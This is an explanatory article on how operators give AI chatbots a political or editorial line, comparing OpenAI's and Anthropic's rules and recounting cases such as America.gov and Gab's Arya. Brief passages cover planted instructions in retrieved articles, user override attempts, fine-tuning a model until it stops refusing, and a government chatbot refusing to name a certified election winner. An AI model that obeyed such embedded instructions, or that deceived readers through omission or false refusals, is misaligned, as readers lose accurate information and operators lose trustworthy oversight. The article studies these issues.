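# Limits on operators customizing an AI model's political and editorial viewpoint

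## What does it mean to give a model an editorial line?

An editorial line is a news outlet's settled political outlook. It shows in the outlet's opinion articles, the stories it covers, the people it quotes and the words it chooses. Publishers, campaign groups and governments now run chatbots and writing tools. Most of them use a language model from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rather than training their own, and give it instructions that can include a political outlook.

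Whether a model should adopt the editorial line of the organisation that deploys it is a separate question from when the firm that trained the model should override that organisation. Someone can think that a conservative newspaper's chatbot should sound conservative and still want it to refuse certain instructions, whichever newspaper gives them.

### Who sends what to whom

Giving a model an editorial line involves three parties. The AI company trains the model and sets the rules for its use. The operator, such as a newspaper that offers its subscribers a chatbot, builds a product on the model. (OpenAI's documents call the operator a "developer".) The user is the person who reads or talks to that product. One firm can be both AI company and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. A product like ChatGPT, which the AI company itself offers to the public, is called a first-party product.

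Suppose a subscriber types a question into the newspaper's app. The question goes to the newspaper's computers, where software combines it with the newspaper's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and any articles the newspaper wants the model to draw on. The software sends the combined text to the AI company, which may add its own instructions before running the model. The answer goes back to the newspaper's software, which may alter it before displaying it, so the subscriber and the AI company never deal with each other directly.

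Labels in the bundle show who wrote each instruction, and the AI company trains the model to rank those authors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks the operator's instructions above the user's and OpenAI's own rules above both. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the *Model Spec*, in December 2025 and August 2026, and mention no change to that order.

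The operator's standing instructions to a model are called the system prompt. (OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own instructions and calls the operator's a "developer message", but in common usage both are system prompts.) A system prompt is written in ordinary prose, like the memo a manager leaves for a temp. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) collected 1,309 of them. The nine that Anthropic had published for its Claude models averaged nearly 12,000 characters, the length of a magazine article, while prompts for single-purpose chatbots averaged under 3,000.

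Some lines in these prompts bear directly on politics. In early July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok in a published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 9 July and added a similar one three days later. On 15 July it added another, telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Changes like these take effect as soon as someone edits the prompt, without retraining the model.

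Users usually see none of this. When Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people, 43% knew that system prompts existed, 45% suspected that something like them did, and 12% had no idea. Over two fifths of those surveyed used AI at least daily, so a newspaper's readers probably know less. An operator can also tell the model to keep the prompt secret. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop instructs its customer-service bot to use empathetic language when it refuses refunds, and to keep that instruction private. If a customer asks to see the instructions, OpenAI wants the model to decline.

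### How an operator can shape the viewpoint

Writing a system prompt is the easiest way to give a model an editorial line. Users see the answers but not the prompt, unless the operator publishes it. The AI company is better placed to see the prompt, which passes through its computers with every request. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an exception for eligible customers, under which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing and its staff cannot review them. Automated safety checks still run on this traffic, but the existing ones examine each interaction separately. They are better suited to finding bomb recipes than political slant, because a consistent lean towards one side may only become visible over hundreds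 of answers.

Many models can search the web before they answer, and an operator can restrict which sites they use. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for operators, describes a setting that takes a list of up to 100 permitted sites or up to 100 blocked ones, and Anthropic offers a similar choice. OpenAI's sample code steers a question about a diabetes drug towards medical databases and public health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. An operator could use the same setting to produce a political slant by permitting friendly think tanks and blocking hostile newspapers. OpenAI requires operators to show citations as prominent, clickable links, so users can see the cited sources, but they cannot see which sites the operator excluded. The operator can also get the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, and can choose whether to show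 it. The AI company receives the filter along with the request, so it can see what the operator allowed or blocked.

A newspaper can also supply articles for the model to read. In this technique, called retrieval, the newspaper's software searches its archive for articles related to the question and pastes the closest matches into the bundle. Even if every article is accurate, the answer will tend to share the archive's slant. The user sees whatever links the newspaper decides to show. The AI company receives the pasted passages but not the rest of the archive or the formula that ranked it, so it cannot tell which articles the search left out.

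Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The operator trains it further on chosen examples, perhaps several thousand questions paired with answers in the style of the paper's editorials. This alters the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so the lean no longer depends on an instruction that a user could extract. Users don't see this training, but the AI company can inspect the examples if the operator trains through the company's own service. If the operator instead downloads an open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can copy, and trains it on its own machines, the AI company sees neither the examples nor the model's answers. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 for teams that wanted to run and customise them on their own infrastructure.

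Finally, the operator can edit the model's output. Its software might cut a paragraph, add the paper's view or replace one term with another throughout. The user sees only the finished text, and the AI company has at most the original. OpenAI acknowledges that its model cannot determine how its output relates to what the user sees. Rules about how a model behaves don't cover this editing, so any limits on it have to come from somewhere else, such as a contract with the operator. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same division, with the Spec covering the model rather than the whole product and separate usage policies covering what people do with it.

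### The layers of an editorial line

A newspaper's editorial line has several layers, and an operator can change one without changing the others.

Open opinion is the most familiar layer, such as the view that the minimum wage should or should not rise. Readers can recognise an opinion and discount it. The choice of stories is harder to notice, because readers can't see the articles a newspaper did not run. For a chatbot, this layer covers what it recommends and what it brings up without being asked. The choice of sources covers whose research an answer relies on and whom it quotes. Wording and framing include vocabulary ("estate tax" or "death tax"), which finding comes first, and what the answer compares it with. Statements of fact are claims whose truth does not depend on anyone's politics, such as the date a law took effect or the number a study reported.

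A model can have a strong slant in the first four layers without a single false sentence, and a fact-checker who went through its answers line by line would pass all of them. OpenAI's own list of ways in which a model might steer someone includes concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", neither of which requires a falsehood. (The list concerns a model with an agenda of its own. Whether a model may carry out an operator's agenda by the same means is a separate matter.)

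A choice of words can include a factual claim. For example, the phrase "job-killing wage increase" contains a claim about employment that could be false.

### Drafting, summarising and answering

How much any of this matters depends on what the newspaper uses the model for.

When a newspaper's editorial writer asks the model to draft an editorial in the paper's voice, the user is a journalist who probably knows about the model's instructions and may have written them. An editor reads the draft, changes it and publishes it under the paper's name. The person who approved the text is still responsible for it, and the public never interacts with the model.

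Summaries and recommendations usually go out without that check, because a paper that summarises every article for every reader can't have an editor approve each summary. A reader who doubts a summary can at least compare it with the original. A summary also creates an obligation to the reporter whose work it condenses, who may work for an outlet with a different line. Recommendations contain hardly any text, so their slant lies almost wholly in the choice of stories, and there may be no single item to correct.

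When a chatbot answers readers directly, the person who asked may be the only one who reads the answer. No editor checks it first, and rivals can't quote it as they could a published article. Readers also choose the subject, so the model will have to answer on subjects where the publisher has no settled view. The publisher is still responsible for offering the chatbot to its readers, but it can exercise that responsibility only in advance, through instructions, sources and testing. The AI company therefore has a larger share of the responsibility, because its training determines whatever the publisher's instructions leave open.

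An AI company would find it hard to write separate rules for drafting editorials and answering readers' questions. According to OpenAI, a model reached through an operator's own software cannot determine whether there is a separate user. The two kinds of request can look the same to the model unless the operator explains which is which.

### Two newspapers, one model

A hypothetical state called Calder raised its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour. One study, from the state university, found that restaurants employed 3% fewer people under 25 afterwards. Another compared counties on either side of the state border and found no measurable change in total employment. Calder's conservative newspaper, the *Ledger*, and its progressive one, the *Voice*, each run a subscriber chatbot on the same model, and both chatbots have access to both studies.

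The *Ledger* writes this system prompt:

> You answer subscribers' questions for the Calder Ledger, a conservative newspaper. The Ledger favours low taxes, light regulation and pay set between employers and workers. When a question touches on policy, give the paper's view and say that it is the paper's. Quote employers where you can. Report research accurately, including findings that count against us. End with one article from our archive.

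The *Voice* writes this one:

> You answer subscribers' questions for the Calder Voice, a progressive newspaper. The Voice favours strong unions, good public services and higher minimum wages. When a question involves policy, give the paper's view and attribute it to the paper. Quote workers where you can. Report research accurately, including findings that count against our views. End with one article from our archive.

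A reader of each paper asks whether the increase cost jobs. The *Ledger*'s chatbot might answer:

> Yes, for young restaurant workers. The government forced the minimum wage up from $12 to $15, and the state university found that restaurants then employed 3% fewer people under 25. Calder's restaurant association says its members stopped hiring beginners. A study of border counties found no measurable change in total employment. The Ledger opposed the increase. Read next: the diner that closed after forty years.

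And the *Voice*'s:

> As far as anyone has measured, employment did not fall overall after the lowest-paid workers won a raise from $12 to $15. A study of border counties found no measurable change in the total. The cleaners' union says many members have given up a second job. The state university, however, found 3% fewer people under 25 working in restaurants. The Voice supported the increase. Read next: a night cleaner's first free weekend.

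| Layer | *Ledger* | *Voice* |
|---|---|---|
| Open opinion | Opposed the increase | Supported the increase |
| Choice of stories | The diner that closed | The cleaner's free weekend |
| Choice of sources | Restaurant association | Cleaners' union |
| Wording and framing | "Forced up"; young workers come first | "Won a raise"; the overall figure comes first |
| Statements of fact | $12 to $15; 3% fewer under-25s in restaurants; no measurable change overall | The same |

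One reader comes away with a yes and the other with a no, yet the two answers report the same findings.

Now suppose the *Voice* replaces the sentence about accurate research with "Do not mention findings that the increase cost jobs." The line about young restaurant workers disappears from the answer. Everything left is true, but the reader asked whether the increase cost jobs, and for one group of workers the evidence suggests it did. The omission misleads the reader much as a false statement would. If the *Voice* also wrote "Say that no study has found any job losses", the bottom row of the table would change too, and the answer would contain a falsehood. The *Ledger* could do the same in the other direction by telling its chatbot to say that employment fell across the whole state. A subscriber to either paper who saw only the answer couldn't tell which version of the prompt the paper was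 using.

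## What do the AI companies' rules let an operator change?

Two sets of rules apply to the *Voice*'s prompts. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, covers the model, and a usage policy covers the operator, which can lose its account if it breaches the policy. Because the two are separate, an operator can break the usage policy with an instruction that the model is supposed to follow. Under OpenAI's rules, this can happen when an editorial line becomes deceptive.

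### OpenAI's order of authority

OpenAI assigns one of five levels of authority to each rule in the *Model Spec* and to each instruction from an operator or user.

| Level | What belongs there | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, such as the ban on manipulating the political views of a specific group | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI's rules that can vary with the product or the user's age | OpenAI |
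| Developer | The operator's instructions, such as "give the paper's view" | OpenAI |
| User | The user's requests, and defaults such as objectivity | OpenAI and the operator; users can also override the defaults |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults, such as not swearing | Anyone, even by implication |

A user can implicitly lift the guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, but overriding a user-level default requires an explicit instruction.

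To settle a conflict, the model first gathers every instruction that might apply from the Spec, the operator and the user. It then discards any that contradict a higher authority, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes, and follows the rest. The model should consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a recipe app's prompt says only that the model gives recipes and culinary advice. If a user asks for sports news, the model should decline, even though no rule mentions sports.

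Instructions in quoted text and search results have no authority of their own. If an old article in the *Ledger*'s archive contained "tell everyone to vote for the mayor", the model should treat the sentence as information, not as an order.

Suppose a subscriber tells the *Ledger*'s chatbot to forget the paper's view and give a neutral answer. The operator outranks the user, so the chatbot should keep giving the paper's view. In a similar example from OpenAI, a pupil tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, but gets only a hint. The *Ledger*'s prompt doesn't forbid the chatbot to explain the other side, though, and by default OpenAI wants its models to argue any position on request, so a subscriber who asked for the best case for the wage increase should get one. If the *Ledger* had written "never present arguments for a higher minimum wage", the subscriber would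 have to find those arguments elsewhere.

OpenAI defends this latitude partly by arguing that operators who restrict their users too much should lose them to competitors in an open market. The argument works well for a shop with an unhelpful chatbot, because customers notice, but less well for political slant, which readers may not notice and some may want.

### Objectivity is a default

Unless instructed otherwise, an OpenAI model should answer from what the company calls an objective point of view. On factual questions, it should follow the evidence. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should describe the laws, norms and competing views without taking a stance, but if someone asks whether slavery should be legal, it should say that slavery is wrong. Where several views have serious support, it should give the strongest argument for each, with attention in proportion to how widely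 the view is accepted and how good the evidence is. In OpenAI's example, a user asks whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and the model covers revenue and fairness, then investment and capital flight, without taking a side.

OpenAI places this default at the user level and says operators and users can customise it to match their preferred viewpoints. In its example, an operator tells the model to answer user messages "from the point of view of someone opposing affirmative action", the practice of giving some preference in hiring or admissions to groups that have faced discrimination. A user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action.

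In the answer OpenAI marks as correct, the model begins with "No" and calls the policy self-contradictory because it fights racial discrimination by discriminating on race. In the answer marked as a violation, the model says it has no opinion but can present varying perspectives. Earlier in the same document, OpenAI gives that reply, word for word, as a correct answer to the same question when no operator has given an instruction, so the hidden instruction alone makes it a violation.

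In a comment below the example, OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know the operator has overridden the default. It generally allows operators to customise models in this way, but some forms of intentional deception break its usage policies and can lead to action against the operator's account. The example doesn't require the operator to tell anyone, and its correct answer doesn't mention the instruction or attribute the opinion to the operator. The *Ledger*, whose chatbot has to say that the view is the paper's, is therefore more open than OpenAI requires.

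In March 2026, OpenAI explained why it anchors objectivity and truthfulness more firmly than tone or style. It wrote that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes" and that an explicit instruction keeps any shift "transparent and legible". That is a good reason when the user writes the instruction, but when a newspaper writes it in a system prompt, the reader relying on the answer can't see it.

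An operator has even more freedom over what the chatbot will discuss. OpenAI treats refusing to discuss a polarising event as a kind of agenda, because silence favours the status quo, and it marks a refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests as a violation. But this rule is only a guideline, so an operator can override it implicitly. The recipe app does so harmlessly, but a newspaper could tell its chatbot to discuss only subjects the paper covers, and the chatbot would then avoid every story the paper had chosen to ignore.

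### Omissions and lies

OpenAI's rule against lying is also a user-level default. It covers untrue statements and what OpenAI calls "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding of the truth. The *Voice*'s instruction to leave out findings of job losses fits that definition, but an operator can override the default with an explicit instruction.

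In OpenAI's example, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know which model it uses. The company's prompt tells the model to deflect questions about this or say it doesn't know. A user asks whether Fred runs on GPT-4 and tells the model to ignore any instruction to hide its identity. OpenAI says the correct answer is that Fred isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. It says the model should comply with operators' requests "without trying to police the truth", but warns that using the model's output to mislead people may violate the usage policies.

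On a plain reading of the Spec, the model should follow both "Do not mention findings that the increase cost jobs" and "Say that no study has found any job losses", because both are explicit instructions. But the example of Fred is about a product's identity, and OpenAI might not extend it to false claims about public policy. OpenAI also promises, in the high-level commitments it calls red lines, not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation or the erosion of participation in civic processes. A newspaper might cross that line by telling thousands of subscribers something false about a policy before a vote, but probably not by leaving out a study.

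The usage policy is then the main obstacle. OpenAI can enforce it only if it notices a violation, but an answer that omits one study looks much like any other short answer.

These rules come from the October 2025 version, and the two later updates don't appear to change them. In its summaries of those updates, OpenAI lists new principles for users under 18, clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises, and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It lists no change to the rules on political viewpoints or on operators' instructions about honesty, though both updates also included small edits that the summaries don't describe.

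### What no operator can change

OpenAI's root rules ban content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. The model can write a persuasive speech for a candidate aimed at the general public. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a series of posts that uses economic anxiety to stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25.

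The ban applies even when the person being targeted asks to be persuaded. In another of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for one candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer information relevant to his interests and the general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring the persuasion to him. OpenAI reasons that if the model complied fully, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

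An ordinary editorial line clearly doesn't break this ban, but one personalised to individual readers could. The *Ledger* may tell every subscriber that higher minimum wages cost young people jobs. But if it gave the chatbot its subscriber records and told it to exploit a 22-year-old waiter's fear of unemployment, the model should refuse.

It is less clear how the rules apply to publications for a particular group. A magazine for pensioners, for example, is written for a demographic group and publishes opinion pieces meant to persuade that group. The root rule refers to manipulation, which suggests that open argument would be acceptable. But one of OpenAI's examples of a forbidden request is for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, and the request doesn't mention fears, insecurities or deception. OpenAI doesn't explain how a magazine could write for a demographic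 group without breaking the rule.

Two further root rules limit how extreme an editorial line can be. The model must not produce content that demeans people for characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and it must not praise or recruit for extremist movements that promote violence. It can still report on such content and movements, and it can quote propaganda to explain why it is harmful. OpenAI's limits leave ample room for ordinary political disagreement. It wants the model to write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, for example, while noting the deaths of millions. A newspaper could have its chatbot argue for sharp cuts to immigration but not call immigrants parasites.

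Campaign groups face a further restriction that applies to them rather than to the model. In a comment on the targeting rule, OpenAI notes that its usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including generating political messages at scale. The model should therefore write that speech if a candidate asks for it, but a campaign that built its speechwriting tool on the model would be breaking its agreement with OpenAI. If the *Voice* endorses a candidate for governor and its chatbot repeats the endorsement to every subscriber who asks about the race, the chatbot is also producing political messages at scale. It is unclear from the comment whether that counts as campaigning or as journalism.

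### Stricter promises for ChatGPT

OpenAI holds its own products, such as ChatGPT, to a higher standard. In these products, it commits to giving people access to trustworthy safety information and to being open about the important rules behind the model's behaviour. It also promises that customisation will not override any principle above the guideline level, including objectivity, except to comply with the law. In March 2026, OpenAI said it will never use system messages in products like ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity.

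The commitment also restricts outside publishers who build inside ChatGPT. OpenAI lets third parties create customised versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs. Where users expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT, OpenAI says the model must not let a third party's customisation introduce biases or omissions that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. The same *Ledger* prompt could therefore be acceptable in the newspaper's own app but unacceptable in a custom GPT, even if both use the same model. Much would depend on whether someone who opens a custom GPT with the *Ledger*'s name on it still expects objectivity.

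OpenAI encourages operators to follow its first-party principles but doesn't require it, because the principles "may not make sense in all cases". It adds that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products. A *Ledger* subscriber can therefore open ChatGPT for a second opinion, but won't learn from it that the *Ledger*'s chatbot was instructed to take an editorial position.

### OpenAI's reasons, and a criticism

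OpenAI says it ranks instructions by who gave them mainly to avoid giving itself too much power. If it trained models to obey only the instructions that seemed good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of adjustable defaults, and accepts that some people will disagree with the result in a particular case. It also wants the rules to be public, so that people can tell whether a behaviour is intended and debate it.

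This is a fair argument against having the model judge every newspaper's politics, but a weaker one for letting an operator override honesty. OpenAI could forbid a false statement about what a study found without deciding whether the minimum wage should rise.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, criticised the hierarchy for a different reason. The first version of the Spec placed some rules above and outside the chain of command, but the early 2025 version moved every rule inside it. Thezvi argued that whoever held the top level could therefore change the rest. That level was then called "platform" and had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed it "root" and placed it above system messages, so that no message in a conversation can override a root rule. This answers part of the criticism, but OpenAI can still rewrite the root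 rules, and operators and readers have no vote.

OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec, which OpenAI usually aims to write up to three months ahead of what its models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over successive models but is still incomplete, so an operator can't assume that the model will follow every instruction the Spec permits.

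### Anthropic's rules on politics

Anthropic has relaxed its political rules twice since the summer of 2025. In August 2025 it announced that narrower limits on deception and voter targeting would replace its usage policy's broad bans on campaign and lobbying content, to permit "legitimate political discourse and research". The current version, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November 2026. In *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, Rijo (2026) compared this version with the previous one and found that Anthropic had removed the ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting.

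The two companies now differ on targeted political content. An OpenAI model should refuse to write political posts aimed at the anxieties of one age group. Anthropic no longer has a general rule against targeting, although it still bans services that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions. The companies also differ on campaigns. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of how its models handle elections, and the requests it wanted them to fulfil included creating campaign content.

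Most of the remaining rules concern deception. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties and policies. It also bans concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, inventing news outlets, and spreading content through supposedly independent sites to hide a common source. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company gathered these rules into one section after it caught state media, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

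These rules therefore let a publisher that owns 20 local papers give all the papers' chatbots the same editorial viewpoint, as long as it doesn't present the papers as unconnected. A lobby group that secretly funds a "local newspaper" breaks the rules, even if every article is accurate.

The policy has no rule on editorial lines as such. It doesn't require a chatbot to be balanced, disclose its outlook or use sources from more than one side. Anthropic also states that its prohibitions don't exclude any entire industry or line of business. The original prompts of both Calder newspapers appear to comply. The *Voice*'s instruction to claim that no study had found job losses would break the ban on false political information. Its instruction to omit the findings would probably break it too, because the ban also covers misleading information.

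However, "misleading" is a broad word, and a strict reader could apply it to the *Voice*'s original answer, which led with total employment and didn't mention the young restaurant workers until near the end. Rijo notes that Anthropic used to reserve the right to restrict a customer's access if it learned of a violation, but now needs only to suspect one. A newspaper with strong views has to trust that Anthropic will not treat its choice of emphasis as deception.

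Anthropic bans using its models to pick out content for a government to censor, but it reserves the right to tailor restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

### Automated journalism

Anthropic no longer requires human review or disclosure for automated journalism as such. Rijo reports that the 2025 policy treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, so a person had to review it and the publisher had to disclose that AI was involved. The current list of high-risk areas includes medical advice, credit decisions and immigration decisions, but not journalism.

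Anthropic's rules now let the *Ledger* publish an editorial that Claude wrote and no editor read. The paper couldn't invent a columnist to sign it, because Anthropic bans fake personas that mislead audiences about where content comes from. The paper's chatbot must still tell readers they are talking to an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface, but it doesn't have to name the model or the company behind it.

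Removing the review requirement matters more for a partisan paper than for a neutral one. The old rule required a human editor to review each automated article before publication, and the editor could catch sentences that distorted the facts to fit the paper's political line. The paper can now choose whether to keep that review.

### What reaches operators who use Claude

To make Claude even-handed, Anthropic rewards it during training for treating different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. This training shapes the model itself, so it also affects operators' products. Anthropic adds further instructions on political neutrality to the system prompt of Claude.ai, its own chatbot, but these do not carry over to operators' products. According to Fortune (2025), Claude is instructed there to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, use neutral terms, and explain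 opposing views well enough to "pass the Ideological Turing Test", meaning that people who hold a view would accept the description as their own.

Operators connect to Claude through an interface called the API, where Anthropic says its published prompts for Claude.ai don't apply. The *Ledger* would start with a model trained towards balance but without Claude.ai's neutrality instructions, and could add instructions to follow its own editorial line.

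The instructions on Claude.ai still apply to many political conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations there touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. These figures exclude conversations in products built by operators.

Whether Claude should follow the *Ledger*'s instruction depends on its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. The constitution distinguishes between Anthropic, operators and users as parties whose instructions count. It treats balance on contested political questions as a default that operators can adjust, much as OpenAI does. It is stricter about honesty. Arguing one side or writing persuasively on request doesn't count as lying, but an operator can't have Claude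 give users false information that could deceive them. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions through selective framing, which would give Claude grounds to resist the *Voice*'s instruction to hide the findings. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that its model's behaviour may fall short of the document.

The table compares the two companies on the choices a partisan operator is most likely to face.

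| May an operator... | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| have the chatbot argue the paper's politics? | Yes, by explicit instruction | Yes; the usage policy has no rule on editorial lines |
| have it hide inconvenient findings? | The model should comply, but the usage policies may forbid it | No, if the result is misleading |
| have it state a political falsehood? | The Spec lets operators override the rule against lying, but the usage policies may forbid it | No |
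| run a political campaign with it? | No, under the usage policies | Yes, without deception |
| aim political persuasion at one demographic group? | No; the model should refuse | No general ban since November 2026, but manipulation is still forbidden |

### Other companies and downloadable models

The other large AI companies also have rules about deception but not about political outlook. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes when they are intended to deceive. It also bans passing off generated content as solely human work for the same purpose. It has no rule on whether a newspaper's chatbot may lean left or right. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, whose weights it released in April 2025, forbids intentional deception, including disinformation, and also forbids presenting the model's output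 as human-written. It has no rule on political outlook either.

These companies' models also differ in how even-handed they are by default, when no operator has told them what political line to take. Fortune reported that on a test Anthropic designed and ran in late 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All of these models have since had successors, and the scores show only default behavior. Grok's score came four months after xAI edited the instructions on political incorrectness in its prompt, but those edits applied to xAI's own chatbot, not to operators' products.

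Once an operator has downloaded a model's weights, the company's rules apply only through the licence, and some licences impose few conditions. OpenAI's two open-weight models, several of Mistral's, and xAI's Grok-1 (2024) were all released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that sets conditions on matters such as copyright notices but doesn't limit what the software is used for. The licence is also irrevocable, so a company couldn't withdraw permission because it disliked what a newspaper did with its model.

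Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires operators to follow an acceptable use policy. If an operator breaks the policy, Meta can terminate the licence, and the operator must then delete the model. But Meta can't delete the operator's copy or watch how the operator uses it. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to learn that a particular chatbot ran on Llama, show that the operator had intentionally deceived people, and persuade a court to act.

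A licence doesn't prevent an operator from changing the model's trained behaviour either. OpenAI can describe its root rules as fixed because operators who use its service can only send messages to the model, and no message outranks a root rule. But an operator that holds the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing requests. That might breach a licence like Meta's, depending on what the operator then did with the model, but it wouldn't breach Apache 2.0.

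A licence works best against organisations that are easy to find and have something to lose. If Meta forbade undisclosed political slant in its next licence, the *Ledger* would probably comply, since it has an address, a legal department and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous site running the same model could continue to hide its slant.

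## What happens when a model is told to take a political side?

Several operators have offered the public a chatbot with a political viewpoint, or something close to one. How strongly that viewpoint showed in the answers depended on whether the operator had changed the model's sources, training or instructions.

### Truth Social and Gab

In August 2025, Truth Social, the social network run by Donald Trump's media company, launched a search tool, Truth Search AI. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine that other firms can build into their own products. Axios asked the new tool and Perplexity's public website the same seven questions for its article *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025). The questions included what crimes Trump was convicted of, whether he lost the 2020 election and whether the new *Naked Gun* film was any good.

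Most of the answers from the Truth Social and public versions were similar, but the two versions didn't share a single source. Fox News was the most common or only source for all seven Truth Social answers, and the other sources were Fox Business, the Washington Times and the Epoch Times. The public version cited Wikipedia, Reddit, NPR and Politico, among others. Perplexity told Axios that Truth Social would be responsible for any limit on sources. Truth Social had announced no limit and its owner didn't reply to Axios, so a filter can only be inferred from the citations. When a writer for the Columbia Journalism Review later asked the tool for the latest news on the Iran war, all ten sources were from Fox News.

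The conservative sources did not make Truth Search conservative. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes: the 62-question Political Compass Test, which gives separate economic and social scores, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. Truth Search was left of centre on both Political Compass scores and was classed as "outsider left" on the Pew quiz. Many of its citations had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting alongside others about Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party.

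Citations this loose suggest that the model answered mainly from its training and attached whatever it found on the permitted sites. A source filter probably matters more for recent news, such as the Iran war, because the model has little other information to use.

Gab, another conservative social network, changed the model itself. Its chatbot, Arya, gave conservative answers to almost every question and landed at the far right of Pew's scale. Asked to rate the parties out of 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. But when Brookings asked each question three times, Arya answered 42.5% of them inconsistently. It also garbled the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Gab may have done the fine-tuning badly, so Arya is weak evidence that political fine-tuning damages models in general.

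### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website where a chatbot answers questions about the federal government. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). When the Associated Press tested it that day, it answered that federal sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 election result, that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*). Trump has disputed or played down all three.

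While he was still speaking at the launch, the site began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions" when asked about the 2020 election or whether Trump had been impeached.

At about 9:15 the next morning, Lotz asked the chatbot who won the 2020 election, and it declined to provide "political commentary, including election results". A colleague in Arkansas who asked was told that Biden had won, and by the afternoon Lotz was getting that answer too. But the chatbot didn't refuse everything that might embarrass the president. The Straits Times, in *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), reported that on the same day the chatbot still cited official price data to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

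The evidence doesn't settle whether the White House caused the refusals, although the headline on Weissert's article blames it. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, told Lotz that there could be innocent explanations. An election question might be close to the limit of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle the question differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could explain the refusals but said the site's guardrails might also be pushing answers towards what the president or his party wants. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the system prompt.

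None of the answers these outlets quoted endorsed a false claim, but the refusals treated a certified election result as a matter of opinion. A government that wanted to avoid contradicting its leader would find this much safer than instructing a model to lie, because declining to discuss politics looks like restraint. An executive order calls for federal agencies to buy models that are both "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and a chatbot that won't name the winner of an election for the sake of neutrality is arguably not truth-seeking.

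### Newspapers' own tools

Established newspapers have been more cautious about giving a chatbot opinions. In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times added an AI feature called Insights to its opinion articles. It labels each article's political position, summarises the argument and generates opposing views, so the model is in effect told to take the side opposite the columnist's.

Under a column about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, the feature almost immediately generated a passage saying that some local accounts had presented the Klan of the 1920s as a response to social change and not as an explicitly hate-driven movement. The paper removed the feature from that column. An instruction to find the other side works for the minimum wage, where both sides have evidence and respectable defenders, but a model that follows it mechanically will also supply another side on a subject like the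 Klan, where the instruction works badly.

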